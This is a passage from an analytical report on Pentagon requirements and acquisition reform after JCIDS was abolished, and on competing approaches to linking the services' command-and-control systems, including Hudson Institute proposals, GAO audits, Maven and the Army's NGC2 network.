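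3. The Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, under the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, explains the problem to companies and runs experiments. It might try three commercial radios alongside a software change to the Army's existing one.
4. The board recommends money for the best solution from the Joint Acceleration Reserve, and the deputy secretary decides. The Army then receives the money in the Pentagon's next budget request.

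The reserve is less flexible than its name suggests. Starting with fiscal 2027, the Pentagon's cost-assessment office creates it by holding back part of the planned budget before the services divide up the rest. A briefing for MHSRS, a military health research symposium, presented the reserve as a way around delays in the services' own spending plans. But the order doesn't change the rest of the budget cycle, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. If the radio succeeds just after the annual review closes, it may have to wait for the next one. The mission elements that Hudson proposed in 2021 would have let officials move money they already had.

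Some old practices may also be returning. The briefing promises an end to 500-page requirements documents, but its list of new paperwork includes a "capstone" document that gives guidance for a whole portfolio. Greenwalt and Patt had mocked the Joint Staff's earlier capstone documents as so broad "you can drive a truck through" them.

Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel at the Mitchell Institute, called the new system an improvement but objected to who runs it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, he pointed out that the Pentagon's policy office writes the National Defense Strategy but has no named role on the board. Budget and Joint Staff officials prepare the board's decisions. The order requires the ranked problems to follow from the strategy, but a strategy rarely settles which of two expensive programs should lose money.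 Those officials may invite any expert they need, so they could consult the policy office, but they do not have to.

Gunzinger also said that under JCIDS the services' vice chiefs, who sit on the oversight council, had supported one another's requirements in exchange for support for their own. The same officers now rank the problems, and they could make similar trades over the ranking unless the board is willing to depart from it.

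### How much of this was Hudson's doing

Greenwalt told the magazine that the new arrangement "aligns quite nicely" with the report's recommendations. The decision to abolish JCIDS is weak evidence of the report's influence, because many people already wanted it gone. Cartwright had called for eliminating it years earlier, and War on the Rocks' *Failures of Imagination* described it as "a death sentence for innovation." Congress had ordered a redesign of the requirements process, and a presidential order had required a review of JCIDS.

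The names of the new bodies are stronger evidence of Hudson's influence. Six months before the order, *Required to Fail* proposed a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" and a "Mission Engineering and Integration Activity," and the Pentagon created bodies with exactly those names and similar jobs. The order's drafters seem more likely to have borrowed from the report than to have drawn separately on the same ideas already circulating among officials, though only they could confirm it. Patt's interview with Michael at Hudson in June 2026 adds little evidence because it took place ten months after the order.

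The Pentagon adopted only part of the design. Greenwalt and Patt wanted problems to come from the combatant commands. Under the order, the Joint Staff still collects the commands' needs, but the council of vice chiefs decides which needs come first. Hudson's analysts probably helped shape the replacement for JCIDS without causing its abolition.

They had also wanted Congress to remove the legal requirement to validate documents, because a later secretary could reverse an order. When Hegseth acted, Congress was considering two bills to speed up buying: Roger Wicker's FoRGED bill in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith's SPEED bill in the House. It put parts of both into the defense act for fiscal 2026. Grady, then the vice chairman, had said that setting requirements faster would be useless without such changes to acquisition. *Durable Defense* (2026), published in October by Greenwalt's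 own institute, AEI, warns that the current reforms will not last without sustained support and structural change.

### Who pays after the experiment

Emil Michael has gained a good deal of authority over new technology. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's chief AI office now all answer to him. He had also cut the list of critical technologies from fourteen to six. But the services still hold most of the money for turning prototypes into equipment that troops use.

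According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a central weakness is that the research office can set priorities but has no legal power to certify that the services' budgets fund them. Congress once gave the office authority to supervise how the Pentagon allocated research money, but removed it in the defense act for fiscal 2020. According to The Washington Times, the office estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 percent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI and hypersonic weapons.

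The research office led work with Indo-Pacific Command on a prototype system to help commanders coordinate attacks across the services. The command wanted the system, but the office could not order any service to pay for it, so it stalled after prototyping. The Pentagon is now handing it to the Air Force as a program, while the Army develops its own command system that focuses heavily on targeting. Faster approval of requirements would not have helped much, because the system already existed and had a willing user.

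GAO asked Congress to consider giving the research office the power to certify research budgets. The services replied that this would cause delays, restrict their independence and add work without improving results. Their objection has some merit, since another round of budget review is the kind of step Hudson's analysts want to remove. The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a section on certification for certain categories of research, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.

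In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, Guerrero-Cordero, Obergfell and Tran (2026) propose giving commanders more power instead. Writing for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, they argue that commanders still depend on other people's processes and often receive equipment designed around one service, with joint use as an afterthought. They want the Pentagon to put a commander in charge of each funded joint problem, with authority to change priorities and direct funds toward integration. They don't count cases to support their argument, but it is discouraging to read fourteen months after the order.

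GAO finished its audit only months after the order and before the first budget that could include the reserve, so it mostly describes the old arrangement. The reserve could fix part of the problem. If the joint fires prototype came up today, the board could offer a service money to adopt it, and the deputy secretary could order the service to put it in its budget. How much this helps depends partly on the reserve's size, and the order sets no amount or percentage. For scale, a separate Pentagon fund for moving new technology into use provided about $800 million across 32 projects in a year, according to Michael. The Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for research and development in fiscal 2026.

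Even a large reserve would mostly pay for the start of a program. If it bought the first thousand radios for the Army, the Army would still have to fund training, spare parts and new software for years, and the radio would have to compete with programs the Army chose for itself. The services may also see the reserve as their own money coming back with conditions, because the Pentagon takes it from the total before they receive their shares. Greenwalt and Patt are counting on a proven product and some starting money to win a service over. GAO's evidence suggests that somebody above the services must also be able to insist. For now that person is the deputy secretary, who has the authority but must choose among hundreds of programs each year, and whose successor may care less about joint problems. The reserve's success will depend on whether each service keeps paying after the first grants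 run out.

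## How to connect the services' command systems

A radio that one service buys for the whole force is of limited use if the other services' computers cannot read its reports. Someone then has to read each report on one screen and type it into another system. Staff in the Pentagon's operations centers still do much of their work this way, which officials call the "swivel chair" approach. It persists because the systems use different data formats and levels of classification.

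There are three main proposals for connecting the services' command systems. The Pentagon could set common standards for every system, join only the systems that each mission needs, or move everyone onto the same commercial software.

### Common standards and central direction

One argument for standards is that the services buy their command systems separately. According to an article in Breaking Defense (2021), they had not necessarily designed their older systems to work together, had spent too much on them to start again, and were developing the next generation separately too. In *Data Summit Syncs Joint Strategy, Standards*, an account of a meeting that the Joint Staff called in January 2021, Eimers (2021) concluded that the services would never share data in a joint fight without standards and an agreed approach.

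The Pentagon's strategy, published in March 2022, presented JADC2 as an approach that "transcends any single capability, platform, or system" (C4ISRNET, 2022). Nextgov's *Pentagon releases JADC2 implementation plan* (2022) reported that the work included setting IT standards that systems would have to meet. Standards are attractive because they cover combinations of systems that nobody has planned. If an enemy destroys the ship that was supposed to fire, a commander can turn to any other launcher that meets the standard.

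By 2025 the Pentagon had made limited progress. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), which drew on interviews with officials from all 11 combatant commands, found the services and commands working largely in isolation six years after the CJADC2 effort began. A senior Air Force official said people now regarded the original goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful. The team coordinating CJADC2 had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several other documents, but Air Force and some command officials said these had not changed how they thought about command and control.

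A clearer document from October 2024 listed 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking a target continuously as it moves between domains. But it did not specify which projects a command should fund first or how to measure progress. GAO listed eight commands with large data-sharing projects of their own, including the Indo-Pacific Command fires prototype that later stalled. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2.

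GAO asked for a framework to guide investment and track progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan for the obstacles nobody was addressing. The Pentagon accepted the last two and partly accepted the first, replying that its existing reviews of related programs would serve the framework's purpose once they matured. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open.

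GAO did not ask for one data standard for the whole military, and the Pentagon's chief AI office told GAO it planned no single data repository or integration layer. The case for central direction had become mainly about common priorities and measures. Even that worries CSBA, the think tank where Clark used to work, which warns that more central control could suppress the "messiness essential to innovation" and make opponents of the people whose help the Pentagon needs.

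Some of the worst obstacles are restrictions on sharing data with allies, which better software would not remove. GAO describes a database that matters to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia but carries a label that bars all foreigners from seeing it. Even if Australia and Japan each have an agreement to share data with the United States, the Pentagon cannot put both on one network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

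### Hudson's case against universal solutions

Clark and Patt published *One-Size-Fits-None* in the same month as the Pentagon's strategy. They argued that the combatant commander is JADC2's real customer, and that a solution meant for every unit in every war would serve that customer badly. The organizers of the Hudson Institute's 2022 event introducing the report wrote that the universal approach could take decades and cost billions of dollars. The time matters more than the cost, since the Army alone requested $3.3 billion for its new command network in fiscal 2026.

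Clark and Patt, in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*, give three reasons to expect the central approach to fail. The military has hundreds of networks to synchronize. Standards fixed in advance suited the landline telephone but cannot keep up with changes in a war. Most units do not operate with another service until they reach a commander's theater, so officials in Washington are guessing which connections those units will need.

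Clark said on *From the Crows' Nest*, the Association of Old Crows' electronic-warfare podcast, that Indo-Pacific Command also has to use the forces it receives, such as a carrier strike group or a brigade, and has little means of mixing their parts. China can therefore predict how those forces will fight, the weakness that decision-centric warfare is supposed to remove. Clark would start with a particular problem, such as how to keep aircraft flying from Kadena, the American air base on Okinawa. The command would work out which kill chains it needed, and engineers would connect the systems involved.

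Hudson Institute's *Russia and China Have the 'Home-Team' Advantage* (2022) newsletter summarizes the report's recommendations, which follow from this. The Joint Staff would give up universal requirements and help commanders rank their problems. The services would design their experiments around those problems. Support agencies would receive money to develop shared tools, and a "mission manager" would oversee a problem as a program manager oversees a weapon. Congress had just ordered a pilot of the mission manager idea in the Pacific.

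On the podcast, Patt defended the approach by citing Gall's law, the idea that working complex systems evolve from simpler ones that worked. Patt's example was the internet, which grew from a few simple uses without a grand design. The example is awkward because the internet also depends on a universal standard. In 1983, the managers of ARPANET, its military-funded predecessor, made every computer on the network switch to a common set of protocols. The history supports starting small but also suggests that a growing network eventually needs rules that everyone follows.

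Clark also acknowledged that the combatant commands had standing task forces in the early 2000s that prepared for war with particular opponents, much as Hudson now proposes. They failed because the services did not support them and the commanders did not want to spend resources on them. Commanders may know their problems best but still neglect connecting systems when a more urgent crisis arises.

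### Integrating forces, beyond connecting networks

Clark and Patt developed the method further with Arun Seraphin in *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a paper from September 2024. Seraphin runs the Emerging Technologies Institute of the National Defense Industrial Association, a defense industry association (NDIA 2024). The evidence is thin for such a broad proposal. It consists of a one-day symposium of government and industry leaders in December 2023, later interviews and the authors' own analysis. Nobody ran a trial comparing the method with common standards.

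The paper centers on the difference between connecting networks and integrating forces. An Army radar and a Navy destroyer are connected if the radar can send the destroyer an enemy ship's position. To act as one force, their crews must also agree on whether they are tracking the same ship, who will fire, who will protect the radar afterward and where the next missiles will come from. Clark, Patt and Seraphin argue that the Pentagon has concentrated on connection because its offices and suppliers are organized around buying networks.

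They propose six principles:

1. Join the systems a mission needs before pursuing universal standards. They call this federated integration.
2. Concentrate on data more than on networks.
3. Build systems from parts that can be swapped, and let people in the field make key decisions about combining them.
4. Use software tools to translate between data formats on demand.
5. Organize the work around shared problems, such as a particular kill chain.
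6. Expect organization and culture to cause more trouble than technology.

GAO's findings on classification and on isolated projects support the last of these well. The others are proposals that still need testing.

Network-centric engineers focus on whether the radar and the destroyer can exchange messages, while data-centric engineers focus on whether the destroyer's computer can use what it receives. To be usable, the radar's report needs labels showing which number is the latitude, when the radar took the measurement, how large the error might be and who may see the report. Any authorized program can then use the report, whichever radio carried it. In *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, Clark and Patt say that radios are becoming less of an obstacle because software can now change how they transmit, while getting data into a usable form is becoming the harder job.

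On-demand translation is meant to make old systems usable without rebuilding them. In Clark's example on the podcast, a satellite finds a target, an F-35 launches a missile at it, and a Reaper drone checks the damage. Programmers would first choose these systems, then write the code that converts each one's data for the next, or have a tool generate it. Patt calls this composing before compiling. One such tool, DARPA's STITCHES, converts messages between military data links.

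Industry has begun to build similar tools. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating CJADC2 Interoperability Factory* describes how a company team took less than five months to build a pipeline that generates translators. The team used an anti-ship mission to decide which translators to make first, and its initial demonstrations linked two widely used message standards. The paper is a company's account of its own product and leaves open how the pipeline performs in combat. Still, it shows that translation and standards can work together, since a translator is much easier to write when both sides already follow a documented format.

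Translation also cannot supply missing information. If the radar does not record its margin of error, the destroyer's crew cannot tell from a translated message whether the position is accurate enough to fire on. Hudson's plan to speed up testing by assessing systems individually, partly in simulation, could miss faults that appear only when the systems work together, as years of testing did with the Patriot.

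### How many links?

Suppose the military has 40 systems. Writing a separate translator for every pair would be impractical, because it would take 780 of them (40 × 39 ÷ 2). With a common standard, each system needs only one adapter, 40 in all, to exchange data with any other, but the owners of all 40 systems have to accept the standard.

Hudson's approach starts with one mission. A kill chain of four systems in sequence needs only three links, and the owners of the other 36 systems don't have to agree to anything. This advantage shrinks as missions are added and disappears at fourteen such chains, which need 42 links if they have none in common, more than the 40 adapters. Those 42 links would connect only about 5 percent of the possible pairs of systems.

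The two approaches also differ in upkeep. Each link connects two systems, so 42 links average about two per system. When a program office updates a system, it may have to repair two translators on average, compared with one adapter under a common standard.

Clark, Patt and Seraphin could answer that real missions overlap. If many chains use the same satellite and the same missile, they can reuse links, and the total number of links grows more slowly. Most of the 780 pairs are also useless. For example, there is no need to connect a submarine's sonar to an Army fuel truck.

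If the four systems in the first chain adopted a standard by themselves, they would need four adapters, only one more than the three links. The adapters are cheap enough, but getting 40 owners to agree on a format and keep to it is difficult. Hudson's proposal is strongest where that agreement would take years. As the number of missions grows, it makes sense to turn the most heavily used translations into standards.

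### Maven and the Army's new network

The third option is to put everyone's data on the same commercial platform. Palantir's Maven Smart System has spread much faster than any Pentagon standard. James Mazol, a deputy to research chief Emil Michael, said in September that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

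Maven has also begun to replace older tools. The AI chief loosely put the number at "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps expanded its license on October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and every Marine command and organization can now use Maven (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a formal program by the end of the fiscal year, which should give it the steady funding that the joint fires prototype lacked.

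The best argument for a shared platform is that people are using it in a war while the standards remain unfinished. But the number of users and targets does not show how well Maven connects the services' weapons, or how many of those strikes would have happened without it. Stanley conceded that the department was good at tactical uses but not yet at linking supply and logistics data. An August 2026 article on RealClearDefense warned that the services could still use Maven in isolation from one another, and that it needs to work with allies' systems as Ukraine's Delta does.

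A platform may also fail when commanders need it most. An analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that China would disrupt the long-distance links that a centralized system depends on, so designers should assume that small units will have to fight with whatever data they hold. Mazol said the Pentagon wants to put computing equipment in containers near the front, which would help, but Congress had not yet funded the program.

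The Army is building its own network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in four layers. Radios and satellites move the data, computers store and process it, a data layer makes it available to different programs, and applications display it to soldiers. Only about 11 percent of the $3.3 billion request for fiscal 2026 was for the data and application layers. Most of the rest was for equipment to carry and process the data, so most of the cost would remain even with clever translation software.

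In *Army Modernization* (August 2026), GAO praised the Army's method. The Army planned monthly trials with one division, collected soldiers' comments, and had revised its statement of needs twice since May 2024. Anduril and Lockheed Martin built competing software for different divisions. This is close to what Hudson's analysts recommend.

But the auditors also found that the Army could not tell whether it could afford to finish. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it had no schedule beyond 2027 for which units would get the network each year, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Officials put the cost of the first division's equipment at over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep, though later divisions could cost more or less. The Army reasonably wanted to learn from its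 prototypes before estimating the total, but a rough range would have given Congress some idea of what it was starting. The Pentagon agreed to produce both the schedule and the estimate.

By then the competition between the two companies had narrowed. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the Army chose Anduril in June to lead the data layer and in October gave it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first $162.8 million will pay to extend the data layer to I Corps, which oversees Army units across the Pacific. Army leaders called a July test in the Mojave Desert a success, but some hardware overheated and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Reporters also found soldiers struggling with new drones that were not connected to the network.

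NGC2 is good evidence for Hudson's advice to start small and revise. It is weaker evidence for organizing the work around joint missions, because the Army chose the problem and began with its own divisions. I Corps will be a better test of the joint approach, since it has to coordinate with other services and allies over thousands of miles.

Clark and Patt also hoped that federated integration would let program offices use many suppliers "rather than betting on a single prime contractor." Anduril agrees in principle that no company should control every element of the Army's system. But all the other parts connect to the data layer, so it would be much harder to replace than an application. Officials raised the same worry in GAO's 2025 audit about an AI software suite used in the Pentagon's experiments. The auditors did not name the supplier, though the description fits Maven. The Pentagon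 can avoid being locked in to a single platform if it owns the interfaces and can take its data elsewhere in a usable form. Without those rights, it could replace the services' separate systems but become dependent on Palantir and Anduril, both of which have had ties to Hudson.

### Measurements that would decide it

GAO and Hudson's analysts agree that the services' efforts are disjointed, and both favor experiments with real users. GAO reports that Central Command could handle ten times as many targets in a day after adopting methods from one series of Pentagon experiments. But GAO expects separate projects to remain slow and wasteful until the Pentagon gives them common goals and measures, while Hudson's analysts expect central goals to become another slow requirements process. They would rather solve individual missions and let the solutions accumulate.

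In an article on joint integration written before the 2025 audit, Clark and Patt said, prematurely, that CJADC2 was regaining momentum because new Pentagon offices had begun to work on specific missions. GAO later found that commands still lacked direction, which suggests that a mission-by-mission approach also needs somebody to choose the missions and compare results. The requirements bodies created in August 2025 might do that.

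Hudson analysts Clark and Patt propose an Integration Readiness Level from 1 to 9 in *Establish Integration Metrics to Prioritize "Glue" for All-Domain Operations*. At the bottom of the scale, only the original developer can connect a system to others. In the middle, another company can connect it with the developer's help, and at the top, another company can connect it alone. The measure would identify equipment that works well but cannot share its data. It would not show whether a complete kill chain works in battle or how much the chain costs to maintain.

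The most useful figure would be the engineering time needed for each additional kill chain. The Pentagon could record the hours needed to connect the first, fifth and twentieth chains, plus the hours spent repairing old links after updates. If the hours per chain fall because teams reuse earlier work, Hudson's approach is scaling. If they stay level while repairs grow, GAO's case for more common direction and the case for standards both become stronger.

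Exercises should also include a mission nobody has prepared for. Controllers could remove a planned sensor, jam the main network and time how long each team takes to build a working replacement. Universal standards ought to do well in this test because they are meant to make unplanned combinations easy. If a team with translation tools is just as fast, the military has little reason to wait for everyone to agree on standards. Controllers should time technical work separately from waits for permission to share classified data, so that delays caused by policy aren't mistaken for software problems.

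The Pentagon should pay a rival company to replace a working part of both Maven and NGC2, including some of the data layer, without help from Palantir or Anduril. If the rival can do this in a few weeks at modest cost, a shared platform is compatible with the open market Hudson wants. If it takes years, or the contract forbids the attempt, the Pentagon is already locked in.
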